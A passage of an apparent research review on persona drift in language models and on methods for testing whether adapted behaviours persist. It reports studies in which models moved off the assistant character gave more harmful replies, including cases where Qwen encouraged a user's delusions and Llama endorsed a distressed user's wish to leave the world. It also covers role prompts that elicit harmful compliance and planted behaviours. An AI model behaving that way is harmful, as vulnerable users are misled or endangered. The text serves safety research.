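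For each character, the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers, at a layer in the middle of the network. They did the same for answers without a role. Then they looked for the direction along which the characters differed most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default assistant lay almost at the second end. To get the final axis, they used a simpler calculation:

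assistant axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations over all fully played characters

A new reply's position on the axis is the dot product of its average activations with the axis. Suppose activations consist of only two numbers, the assistant's average is (4, 1) and the characters' average is (1, 1). The axis is then the difference, (3, 0). A reply with average activations (3, 5) gets a position of 9, and one with (1.5, 5) gets 4.5, which is further from the assistant. The second number has no effect because the assistant and the characters have the same average for it. Likewise, the real axis misses any change that does not separate the assistant from the average character.

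Adding the axis to a model's activations or subtracting it changes how the model behaves. When prompted to be an economist, Qwen normally still named Alibaba as its developer. When the researchers moved its activations away from the assistant end of the axis, it gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Stronger shifts often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

### Topics that move a model along the axis

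Lu and colleagues then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each subject. The models under study had no system prompt. When they helped with coding or writing, they drifted slightly but stayed within the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they drifted much further. This happened in all three models under study, whichever model played the user.

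Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept models near the assistant end. Emotional disclosures, demands that the model describe its inner experience and requests for a distinctive literary voice moved them away. The latest user message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in a reply's position. A conversation may therefore drift mainly because its later messages are more personal or philosophical, rather than because it is long.

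Models further from the assistant end were also more likely to give harmful answers. In one test, a model answered an innocent question in character, then received a harmful request. The distance of the first answer from the assistant end correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful replies to the request. An angel and a demon character lay about equally far from the assistant end, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

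The researchers also describe individual conversations that went badly. Qwen told a user with growing delusions about AI, "You're touching the edges of something real", and Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. These are selected cases, so they do not show how often this happens.

A model can also move back towards the assistant character. When a prompt made Qwen play a broker of insider information, it began far from the assistant end, but several requests for ordinary explanations brought it back. It had complied with the earlier unethical requests, but it then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the attempts. The trained assistant can therefore be the default to which a model returns. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026), for example, an agent identified itself as Claude after losing its persona prompt.

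### The far end of the axis is not the base model

The axis runs from the assistant to an average of characters that post-trained models played on request, not to the base model. The conversation experiments included no base models.

In the first of two other tests on base models, Lu and colleagues fed the answers written by post-trained Gemma into its base version and recorded the activations. For every character, the base model's activations pointed in nearly the same direction as the post-trained model's (a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction). The base model evidently already distinguishes a consultant's writing from a bard's. However, both models were reading the same text, so the comparison doesn't show how the base model would write on its own.

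In the second test, Lu and colleagues added the axis to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". Pushing toward the assistant end made the models describe therapists, consultants and other helpers more often, and people with a spiritual or religious purpose less often. They conclude that the assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters from pretraining, and that post-training adds traits such as being an AI.

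If so, a base model can produce text from both ends of the axis. Its text might well be near the assistant end when it continues a transcript of patient technical support. A post-trained model that starts to talk like a mystic has moved toward one kind of text its base model can write, but not toward the base model's behaviour as a whole.

### Holding a model near the assistant end

Limiting movement along the axis shows whether a model's position affects what it does. Lu and colleagues set a floor, roughly at the assistant's typical position, and corrected the activations whenever they fell below it:

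corrected activations = activations + (floor − position) × axis

The axis is scaled to length 1, so if the floor is 5 and the position is 3, the correction adds twice the axis and raises the position to 5. A position of 7 is already above the floor, so it doesn't change. Correcting a single layer had little useful effect, so the method corrects 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

This reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on prompts that tell a model to play someone willing to comply with harmful requests. Overall scores for following instructions, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. The researchers chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so the figures may be somewhat too favourable. When they replayed the troubling conversations with the same user messages, the corrected models no longer encouraged the delusions, and they suggested that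 distressed users seek contact with other people.

Movement away from the assistant end therefore helps cause the harmful behaviour. But the correction would help in the same way whether the model was returning to its base model's behaviour or drifting toward a new character.

### Personal questions in the middle of coding sessions

*ContextEcho*, by Ding, Yu and colleagues, studied real work instead of simulated conversations. Twenty-nine people donated 57 sessions with Claude Code or Codex CLI, programs in which a model reads files, runs commands and edits code. The sessions ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns, and most were programming work.

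To test a model partway through a session, the researchers copied the conversation up to that point, added a question to the copy, and discarded the copy after the model answered. The original session never contained the question, so one measurement could not affect the next. As a control, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same length and pattern of turns.

A judging model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual assistant manner. When the question was about the model's favourite programming language, an answer saying it had no personal preferences would score 3. An answer that chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant" scored 0. The drift gap is the score after filler minus the score after the real session.

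The researchers first gave 23 models the same long Claude Code session, which had 1,242 user turns and 9,643 steps (messages from either side). They tested most models at 12 positions in the session. The main score came from five questions about the model's own experience of coding. Seventeen of the 23 models had a gap of at least 0.30.

| Model | Score after filler | Score after real session | Drift gap |
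|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.47 | 2.00 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.62 | 2.65 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.88 | 0.93 | −0.05 |

The similar gaps in the last two rows probably have different causes. Llama kept its assistant manner. Opus 4.1 talked freely about its preferences even after filler, so its score had little room to fall. Ding and colleagues regard the stability of Opus 4.1 as an important open question. Part of the explanation may be that the scale treats disclaiming preferences as the normal assistant manner, which does not suit this model.

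The change was also narrow. In six models that drifted, questions about the model's coding preferences and its relationship with the user produced average gaps of about 0.6, while questions such as "Who are you?" produced a gap of only 0.09. Answers to factual questions did not change. The models still identified themselves as AI systems, but they expressed opinions and feelings more readily.

Some effects mattered more in practice. When told to output one command with no introduction, four Claude models complied 17.5 to 52.9 percentage points less often after real sessions than after filler. In a test on one of these models, compliance was unaffected when the format fixed the exact output, such as a yes or no.

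### An early shift, and a small one in some models

The drift appeared early rather than building up gradually, so it does not need a very long context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a gap of 0.68 after the first step of the session. Sonnet 4.6 had almost none at step 5 but reached 0.68 by step 25. When Ding and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. Replacing earlier parts of a session with a summary hardly changed the gap (an average of −0.03 over 169 such events).

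Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects shifted the answers about as much as the real session did, with differences of less than 0.02. This rules out the explanation that the model gradually adapts to a particular user or task. Real coding work of any kind seems to be enough to cause the shift, even when the session is not coherent.

One possible reason is imitation. Claude wrote the replies in the session the researchers gave to all 23 models, so models from other companies were continuing a transcript written in Claude's style. In the larger experiment, Claude Code sessions caused about twice as much drift in the same model as Codex sessions. This fits the imitation explanation, although the two groups of sessions could differ in other ways. Having each model work through its own session would test the explanation.

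The size of the effect depends on the judge and the reference. For Sonnet 5, the average gap was 0.17 with the main judge but ranged from −0.12 to 0.17 across five judging models, so the results conflict on whether it drifted at all. With every judge, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 drifted more than Sonnet 5. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 and GPT-6 had almost none.

When the baseline was a fresh conversation instead of filler, the gap for Sonnet 5 was 0.68, about four times as large, so most of that gap also appeared with meaningless text. The filler comparison understates the change if "the default" means how the model answers at the start of a chat. Filler is the better baseline for isolating the effect of real coding work.

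### A reminder that supplies the answer

The reminder that Ding and colleagues tested on strict output formats also raised the scores for manner. The reminder is an exchange of about 78 tokens, and they again compared it with exchanges of the same structure on unrelated topics. The table shows Sonnet 5's average scores over ten sessions.

| Text added to the session | Average score (0–3) |
|---|---|
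| None | 1.54 |
| Exchange about note headings | 1.90 |
| Exchange about unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Exchange about numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Reminder with a format example | 2.91 |
| Same instructions twice, without the example | 2.99 |

The unrelated exchanges had between a quarter and a half of the reminder's effect, so part of the recovery seems to be a general reset that any orderly interruption can cause. The reminder's effect also lasted. In Sonnet 4.5, scores were still at the maximum after 20 more exchanges about coding.

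The reminder included the sentence "You don't have aesthetic preferences", which is close to the answer the judge rewards, so a high score may show only that the model followed an instruction. For example, the reminder raised Opus 4.1's average to 2.77, far above the 0.88 it scored after filler. This was new behaviour for the model rather than a return to its usual behaviour.

### Why coding looked stable in one study and not in the other

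Lu and colleagues found that conversations about coding kept models close to the assistant character, while Ding and colleagues found that models drifted in coding sessions. Ding and colleagues point out that their sessions were far longer, but length is unlikely to be the main reason for the difference, since several models had drifted within 25 steps.

A more important difference is when each team took its measurement. Lu and colleagues recorded activations while the models were helping with code. Ding and colleagues interrupted the work to ask a personal question, which is close to the kind of message that moved models away from the assistant character in Lu and colleagues' study. A model could behave like an assistant while it fixes a bug and still talk more freely about itself when someone asks. The filler control does not rule this out, because the coding session may change how the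 model reacts to the question.

The settings also differed, as each model wrote its own replies and used no tools in the simulated conversations, while the donated sessions contained commands, file contents and another model's replies. Models trained to have a persona show less of it when they work as agents than when they chat, so the agent setting alone could affect the results.

Of the two models that appear in both studies, Llama 3.3 70B was stable in both. Qwen 3 32B stayed near the assistant end in simulated coding conversations but had a positive drift gap in all 57 donated sessions, with an average of 0.47. So the choice of models does not fully explain the disagreement.

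Ding and colleagues tested whether the axis could explain Qwen's drift. After part of a coding session, they pushed Qwen's activations back toward the assistant end. Its position on the axis recovered, but its manner score fell by 0.24. The manner of answering may therefore depend on something the axis leaves out. However, they steered at only one layer, whereas Lu and colleagues had to correct several layers at once to get a useful effect. It would help to project the donated sessions onto the axis while the model is still coding, and to ask the personal questions at the end of the simulated conversations.

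### Where models end up when they talk to each other

When models converse without a human steering them, they tend to settle into recurring patterns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. They converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style, and subtracted the average embedding for its topic.

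Models that talked to themselves started in a similar region and then moved apart. Claude Haiku 4.5 increasingly commented on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 stayed rational and combative. This also happened when the researchers removed the debating roles, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

Ko and Geiping also calculated a separation score for each model and treated values above 1 as evidence that its endpoints form a distinct group. But this score cannot be below 1. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, so two groups with the same centre and spread would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than 2. The diverging paths and the repeated runs are better evidence than this score.

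Changing a model's conversation partner changed where the model ended up. On a scale where 0 means the model ends where it does when talking to a copy of itself and 1 means it ends where its partner does, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Haiku averaged 0.27. The end state therefore depends on the kind of conversation as well as the model.

The best-known end state of long conversations is the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic reported in 2025. About 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols and near silence. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) looked for the same pattern in seven models that talked to themselves for 60 messages without a task. Four of them (Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) reached a spiritual or symbolic phase in the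 first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Haiku 4.5 mostly did not.

Such states are drift to something new if the default is how the model behaves in a fresh chat, because it begins these same conversations as an ordinary assistant. The drift is predictable, and the states resemble defaults in that the model reaches them repeatedly without anyone asking it to. Their mystical tone resembles that of Llama and Gemma after a strong push away from the assistant end of the axis. Projecting these conversations onto the axis would show whether the resemblance extends beyond tone.

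### Closer to the base model on one measure, further away on another

One result does look like a return to the base model. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave models a psychological questionnaire about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Eight post-trained models scored below the human average on all four scales. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on three of the scales, and its post-trained version scored significantly lower on those three. After long conversations with themselves, the scores of six post-trained models moved back toward the human range.

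These results do not establish that the conversations undid some of the post-training. The researchers compared only one base model with its post-trained version, both Llama models, and held no such conversations with either. An answer closer to the human average is also not necessarily closer to the answer that a model's own base version would give.

The safety results, however, suggest that the long conversations were not returning models to their base versions. Post-training had made Llama more likely to respond safely to hazardous scientific requests, so a return to the base versions should have made responses less safe. Instead, responses became safer in all five models that had room to improve, though only marginally in GPT-4.1 nano. The spiritual content may not have caused the improvement, because a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek more resistant to harmful requests.

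Base and post-trained models can also become more alike without either reverting. According to *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025), the gap between their predictions shrinks as an answer gets longer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment training mainly changes the first tokens of an answer and leaves later predictions close to those of the base model. But a base model given the first half of a polite answer will probably finish it politely, in which case the context has made the base model behave like the assistant.

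The same could happen over a whole conversation. After a hundred replies from an assistant, a base model would probably write another in the same style, so if the post-trained model's reply matched it, that would not show which model had moved. A better test would give both models the same transcript, ask questions that the base model then answers differently from the usual assistant, and check whether the post-trained model's answers move toward the base model's. Without that comparison, a departure from the assistant character is not evidence that the model has returned to base-model behaviour.

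## How to test whether an adapted behaviour lasts

Several of the experiments described so far lacked a comparison that would have settled what they found, such as a base model given the same transcript, or training answers written by an unrelated model. A good test plans these comparisons in advance. It has five steps, whether the disturbance is further training, compression or a long conversation:

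1. Choose the reference model, and measure the behaviour in it and in the adapted model.
2. Apply the disturbance in increasing doses to the adapted model and to an untreated copy, meaning a copy of the reference model that never had the adaptation.
3. Measure the behaviour in both after each dose.
4. Measure general ability at the same points.
5. Repeat the procedure with different random seeds.

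For example, a library might fine-tune an assistant to ask a clarifying question when a request is vague, raising the rate at which it does so from 20% to 80% of vague requests. If the library then wants to train the assistant further on catalogue records, it needs to know whether this behaviour will last.

### Before the disturbance

The library is asking about its own fine-tuning, so it should compare the fine-tuned assistant with the version from just before. To claim that the assistant had returned to its pretrained behaviour, the library would also need to compare it with the base model. The assistant should be given the same requests before and after fine-tuning, including some unlike the training examples, to show how far the new behaviour extends beyond them.

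The test must also be one where the score can rise or fall. In *ContextEcho*, Ding and colleagues tested whether a reminder would help models keep to strict output formats. Their first attempt used five formats, and each prompt emphasised the required format three times. All 900 answers complied, with or without the reminder, so the test could not have shown an effect. They then tried nine harder formats and kept the four that models followed between 30% and 90% of the time without the reminder.

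### Choosing the doses

For further training, the dose is the number of steps. For compression, it can be the number of bits removed, and for merging, it can be the reference model's share of the average. In a conversation, it is the number of turns or tokens.

A researcher needs to test several doses to tell whether a score settles at the default or only passes through it. The highest dose should be strong enough to harm general ability, to show whether that ability or the adapted behaviour is lost first.

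If the test involves further training, an unrelated model should write the new training answers, so that they don't teach the reference model's default behaviour.

### The untreated copy

Further training can change any model's score, whether or not someone adapted the model first. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, show how much this can matter. They trained two small assistants, Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B" in multiple-choice questions. Their score is the share of questions on which a wrong hint makes the model switch to the suggested answer, counting only questions it answers correctly without a hint.

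Researchers compared four methods of training a model to answer a question that includes a hint as it would answer the same question without the hint. One method matches the answer text across the two versions, one the activations, one the attention, and one the rate at which the model gives the hinted answer. All four lowered the score. The researchers then fine-tuned each model for 125 steps on harmless instructions and calculated the fraction of this improvement that it lost (1 minus the retained fraction).

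The Gemma models seemed to have lost between 19% and 45% of it. But the original Gemma, given the same fine-tuning, also became more likely to follow wrong hints.

| Gemma model | Wrong hints followed, before and after | Apparent loss | Loss beyond the untreated copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, untreated | 49.0% → 58.9% | – | – |
| Matched answer text | 11.6% → 18.5% | 0.187 | −0.079 |
| Matched activations | 24.1% → 33.0% | 0.355 | −0.044 |
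| Matched attention | 25.7% → 36.3% | 0.452 | 0.026 |
| Matched answer rates | 9.1% → 19.9% | 0.269 | 0.020 |

The last column comes from this formula:

loss beyond the untreated copy = (change in the adapted model − change in the untreated copy) ÷ (default score − adapted score)

The standard deviations over three seeds were between 0.06 and 0.11, so none of these losses is clearly different from zero. The fine-tuning made Gemma more suggestible in general, and the apparent relapse was one example of this.

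The result holds only for the kind of hint used in training. On other kinds, the Gemma models with matched activations and matched attention lost 0.42 and 0.50 of their improvement, respectively, beyond the change in the untreated copy. The gains on unfamiliar prompts did not last as well, although these figures lack a scoring correction the researchers applied elsewhere.

Subtracting the loss from 1 gives a corrected retained fraction, which is simply the gap between the two models after the disturbance divided by the gap before it:

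corrected retained fraction = (untreated score after − adapted score after) ÷ (default score − adapted score)

Suppose the library's assistant asks a clarifying question for 56% of vague requests after the catalogue training, down from 80%. The ordinary retained fraction is (20 − 56) ÷ (20 − 80) = 0.6, so the assistant seems to have lost 40% of the habit. But the same training also reduces the untreated copy's rate from 20% to 8%, perhaps because catalogue records never contain questions. The corrected fraction is (8 − 56) ÷ (20 − 80) = 0.8, which means half of the apparent loss was a general effect of the new data.

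Comparing the adapted model with an untreated copy can also reveal a loss that the ordinary formula misses. Glass and colleagues edited SOLAR-10.7B to give shorter answers, and by the ordinary formula the model kept 0.96 of the change after RL. But the same RL also shortened the unedited model's answers, from 126.5 tokens to 111.6. The gap between the two models shrank from 54.4 tokens to 37.1, so the corrected fraction of the change kept was 0.68.

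The adaptation itself may also need a control. Gupta and colleagues trained another copy of Gemma on the same answers and instructions as the first method in the table, but with no hints in the prompts. This copy improved about two thirds as much as the one trained with that method, so a large part of the change had little to do with learning to ignore hints.

### Points or odds?

Subtracting the control assumes that the disturbance would move both models by the same number of percentage points, which is doubtful when one starts near 0% or 100%. One can instead compare odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

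In the library example, the adapted assistant's odds of asking a question fell from 4 to 1.27, a factor of 3.1. The untreated copy's odds fell from 0.25 to 0.087, a factor of 2.9. By this measure, the training affected both almost equally. Putting the logarithms of the odds into the corrected formula gives a retained fraction of 0.97 instead of 0.8.

The choice of scale also changed the ranking of the Llama models that Gupta and colleagues tested. The model with matched activations lost the most beyond the untreated copy in percentage points (0.16 of its improvement). The model with matched answer rates had the largest increase in odds. The share of wrong hints it followed rose by only 15 points, from 4.2% to 19.2%, but its odds of following one grew more than fivefold, compared with about 2.5-fold for the model with matched activations and 1.9-fold for the original.

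Neither scale is always right, so researchers should choose one before they see the results but report both. If the two scales lead to different conclusions, the experiment hasn't settled the question. Gupta and colleagues wrote down their predictions in advance, and only 14 of the 27 scored outcomes matched them.

### How many runs are enough

Another set of prompts might have given different scores, and another training run might have produced a different model. The bootstrap is a common way to estimate how much the choice of prompts affects a result. It draws many random samples from the existing prompts and recalculates the result for each. Glass and colleagues used the same prompts for the original, edited and fine-tuned models in each sample, so a hard prompt affected all three. The retained fraction of SOLAR's brevity after SFT was −0.03, with a 95% interval of −0.18 to 0.10.

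Measuring how much training runs differ requires repeating the training, because the bootstrap does not capture this variation. Glass and colleagues repeated the training for one condition, the Qwen model edited to stop refusing and then trained with RL. Five runs gave refusal rates between 13% and 16%, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 0.013 in the retained fraction. But the behaviour hardly changed in that condition, so the runs had little room to differ. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, where scores did change, the apparent losses had standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.18 across seeds. Repeat runs are most useful in conditions where the behaviour seems to revert.

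### Where the retained fraction misleads

The fraction becomes unstable when the adaptation changed little. An error of 3 percentage points in the final score shifts the fraction by 0.06 if the original change was 50 points, and by 0.6 if it was 5 points. On unfamiliar kinds of hint, the Llama model with matched activations had improved by fewer than ten points. After the harmless fine-tuning, it seemed to have lost 2.54 times its improvement, but the loss beyond that of the untreated copy was 0.29 times the improvement. Gupta and colleagues sensibly did not calculate the fraction when the improvement was below five points. Reporting the raw scores next to the fraction also helps.

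A score near its maximum or minimum can hide a change in behaviour. Glass and colleagues generated answers by always choosing the most likely next token. With that method, the refusal rate stays at 100% even if the model's probability of starting a refusal falls from 99% to 55%. Measuring the probabilities directly, or sampling several answers to each prompt, would reveal the weakening before the behaviour disappears.

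Retained fractions above 1 also need careful interpretation, because they can suggest that the disturbance strengthened the adaptation. Llama-3.1-8B, edited for brevity and then trained with RL, had a retained fraction of 1.09. But RL also shortened the unedited model's answers, from 169.8 tokens to 131.3, and correcting for this lowers the fraction to 0.64. The edited model's answers were shorter after RL, but the edit accounted for less of their brevity than before.

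Finally, the fraction tracks only one score, so it can't show what has replaced the behaviour. If the library's assistant stops asking questions, it may have gone back to answering directly or started sending every reader to the information desk.

### Measuring the distance to two models

The remedy is to compare the disturbed model's output with that of both the reference model and the adapted model. When the probabilities are available, the usual measure is the KL divergence:

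KL(P, Q) = sum over all possible outputs of P × log(P ÷ Q)

Here P is the probability the disturbed model gives to an output, and Q is the probability the comparison model gives to the same output. In practice, researchers calculate the divergence for the next token at many positions in the same texts and average the results. *DRIFT* (2026), a paper on training models for multi-turn tasks, relies on two properties of the divergence. It is zero only when the distributions are identical, and it is infinite when the comparison model gives zero probability to something the disturbed model sometimes produces.

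Suppose the library tries two longer training runs, and after each one the assistant asks questions in 30% of cases. The ordinary retained fraction is 0.17 for both runs, but they differ in how the assistant responds in the other 70% of cases.

| Model | Answers directly | Asks a question | Sends reader to the desk | KL from reference | KL from adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 78% | 20% | 2% | 0 | 0.87 |
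| Adapted | 18% | 80% | 2% | 0.85 | 0 |
| After run A | 68% | 30% | 2% | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| After run B | 18% | 30% | 52% | 1.55 | 1.40 |

After Run A, the assistant is close to the reference model, so it has reverted. After Run B, it is far from both, so it has either drifted to something new or suffered general damage. The ability test should help to tell which.

The table also shows that KL divergence depends on the order in which two models are compared. It is 0.87 from the reference to the adapted model and 0.85 the other way, so a study should use the same order throughout. Further training will also move a model away from both comparison models by teaching it new material. To estimate the size of this effect, a study can give the untreated copy the same training and then measure the distance between it and the reference model.

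Most tokens in an answer have nothing to do with the adapted behaviour, so the average divergence over ordinary text can stay small while the behaviour weakens, as happened with LLaMA-3.1-8B's safety in the study by Bach and colleagues. It makes sense to calculate the divergence separately for prompts that should bring out the behaviour and prompts that shouldn't.

Measuring a model's distance from another company's model is much less informative. *Drift No More?* (2025) used GPT-4.1 as a fixed reference in multi-turn tasks and found that the divergence of two Llama models from it levelled off at about 15.0 and 17.5. Much of that distance is probably due to Llama and GPT-4.1 being different models. The levelling off also doesn't show that the Llama models stopped changing, because a model can change while staying equally far from the reference. Testing whether a Llama model was returning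 to its default would require comparing its output with its own unprompted output.

### Summing up a curve

The simplest summary of several measurements is the last one. It is easy to understand, but it depends on when the researcher stopped.

A half-life is the dose that removes half of the behaviour. If a model keeps the same share r of the behaviour at every step, then

half-life = log(0.5) ÷ log(r)

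Vo and colleagues passed a preference for owls from model to model and calculated that each generation kept 89.8% of the previous one's owl answers, which gives a half-life of 6.4 generations. But the calculation starts at generation 1, after the steepest fall. Measured from the first owl-trained model, the preference halves by about generation 2. The probe reading also fell more slowly as the experiment went on, by 3.2 percentage points per generation in the first half and 0.9 in the second. Vo and colleagues warn that their estimates do not show that a constant rate fits the data. It is safer to report the first dose at which less than half of the behaviour remains, because this assumes nothing about the shape of the curve.

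The area under the curve takes results at all the tested doses into account. Suppose two assistants are tested at five equally spaced doses, starting from zero. One has retained fractions of 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other has 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. They end at the same value, but the area divided by the range of doses is 0.8 for the assistant that declined steadily and 0.65 for the one that dropped at once. This figure still depends on the range. If the test had run ten times as long and both had stayed at 0.6, their figures would be almost equal.

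None of these summaries distinguishes a return to default behaviour from general damage to the model. One can separate the two by plotting the loss of the adapted behaviour against the loss of ability, as in the study that used pirate talk to remove planted behaviours. The plot also makes it possible to compare disturbances that have no common unit, such as a hundred training steps and a reduction to 4-bit precision. However, the result depends on the ability test. If the new training data consist of mathematics, scores on a mathematics test may improve while the model gets worse at everything else.

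### Testing a conversation

When the behaviour comes from a role or instruction in a prompt, the untreated copy is the same model without that prompt, in an equally long conversation with the same user messages. Test questions should be asked in a copy of the conversation, as in *ContextEcho*.

Access to a model's probabilities is often impossible, and researchers then have to compare texts. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, did this for simulated conversations in which one model played a person seeking advice and another responded. Before the conversation and at intervals during it, they asked the advice-seeker what principles guided its decisions, how it coped with stress and what motivated it. They turned each answer into an embedding and calculated

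drift = 1 − cosine of the angle between the first answer and the current one

The score is 0 if the embeddings point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It does not depend on their lengths, and it equals half the squared distance between the embeddings once both are scaled to length 1.

The score shows how much a character's answers have changed, but not whether they have moved toward the model's default. Imagine embeddings with only two numbers, in which the character's first answer is (1, 0). Later answers of (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) both have a drift of 0.2. If the same model without the role would answer (0, 1), the first answer was at a distance of 1 from the default. The answer (0.8, 0.6) is closer to the default, at a distance of 0.4, while (0.8, −0.6) is farther away, at 1.6. Luo and Laban measured only the distance from the first answer, but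 their score could become a test of reversion if someone also measured the distance from the answers of the model without the role.

The score also depends on the assumption that rewording an answer hardly changes its embedding. Asking each question several times at the start would show how much the answers normally vary. Some change may also be appropriate, since a worried character who has received good advice might reasonably give a different answer about how it copes with stress.

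### Programs and models as graders

A program can directly check some behaviours, such as an answer's language, length or format. These checks give the same result every time, but they can measure the wrong thing. The method that matched answer rates left Gemma choosing D on 54% of questions without a hint. A model that chooses D regardless of the hint will appear to ignore every hint that names another letter. When Gupta and colleagues corrected for this, the method's apparent reduction in hint-following fell from 54% to 18% for hints placed just after the answer options.

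The disturbance can also make the measurement unreliable. Gupta and colleagues had planned to read each Gemma model's choice from the first token of its answer. After the harmless fine-tuning, the first token no longer matched the full answer often enough, so they had to score the full answers instead. Answers that a program cannot parse cause a similar problem. One part of *ContextEcho* measured whether context from a real programming session helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 choose the right next command. The context gave an advantage of 0.147 when answers without a valid command were left out. Counting those answers as failures reduced the advantage to 0.105, which was no longer statistically significant.

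For refusals, manner or character, most studies use another model as a judge. The usual measure of agreement between two graders is Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Raw agreement can make a grader look more reliable than it is, because some agreement happens by chance. Glass and colleagues compared a model judge with a list of 22 typical refusal phrases, and the two agreed on 92.4% of 3,000 answers, with a κ (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.84. In *SPASM*, two people agreed on 92.0% of 200 conversations, but κ was only 0.72. One label was much more common there, so chance alone would have produced agreement on about 71% of conversations, compared with 52% of answers in the refusal study. Most of the disagreements about refusals came from answers that opened with a warning and then complied, which the phrase list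 counted as refusals.

If a grader misses a fifth of all refusals in every version of a model, the retained fraction stays the same, because its numerator and denominator shrink by the same proportion. But grading errors do distort the fraction if the disturbance changes the grader's error rate, for example by making the model give warnings more often before it complies.

The reliability of Luo and Laban's judge depended on the condition. They looked for "echoing", in which the advice-seeker slips into the adviser's role and says things like "Have you thought about creating a budget first?" Under the standard set-up, where echoing was common, people confirmed 97% of the cases the judge flagged. They then relabelled the conversation history so that each model could tell its own messages from its partner's. When GPT-4o-mini played both parts, the judge still flagged 7.2% of conversations, but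 people found no echoing in any of them. People should therefore check a sample of conversations from every stage of a test, without knowing which stage each conversation comes from.

Results from a small sample can be misleading even when judges agree. With five answers per condition in *ContextEcho*, one judge found that a coding session made Claude Haiku 4.5 less assistant-like (a gap of 0.80), while the other found a slight change in the opposite direction (−0.20). With 125 answers per condition, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.82. For DeepSeek V3, both judges gave a gap of −1.00 at first, partly because some of its answers were empty, but the gaps were 0.44 and 0.54 with the larger sample.

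*SPASM* also shows that questionnaires can miss most of an improvement in behaviour. Relabelling the history lowered the drift in GPT-4o-mini's answers to the three questions by only 0.024 to 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 2, yet human judges found echoing in 82% of conversations before the change and in none after it. With DeepSeek, the answers about motivation did not reliably change, while echoing fell from 41% to none.

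### Matching the test to the question

| Question | Test | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Did the behaviour ever reach this kind of prompt? | Score familiar and unfamiliar prompts before the disturbance | Mistaking a behaviour that never spread for one that disappeared |
| How much of it survives further training or compression? | Corrected retained fraction, with an untreated copy | A small original change, scores near their limits, or a result that depends on the scale |
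| Did the model return to its default or become something new? | Distance to both the reference and the adapted model | Training answers written by the reference model, or an average dominated by unrelated text |
| Is the loss specific or general damage? | Loss of behaviour plotted against loss of ability | An ability test that resembles the new training data |
| How quickly does the behaviour fade? | First dose below half, or area under the curve | An arbitrary range of doses, or a half-life that assumes a constant rate |
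| Does a trace remain after the behaviour has gone? | Relearning test, or a probe of the activations | Familiar wording speeds up relearning, or the trace has no effect on behaviour |
| Does a prompted role give way to the default? | The same conversation with and without the role, compared by conduct | Measuring only the distance from the first answer |
| Does length or content cause the change? | Meaningless filler of equal length | The filler itself changes the answers |
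| Can the grader be trusted? | Human labels for a sample from every stage | High raw agreement when one label is rare, or too few answers |
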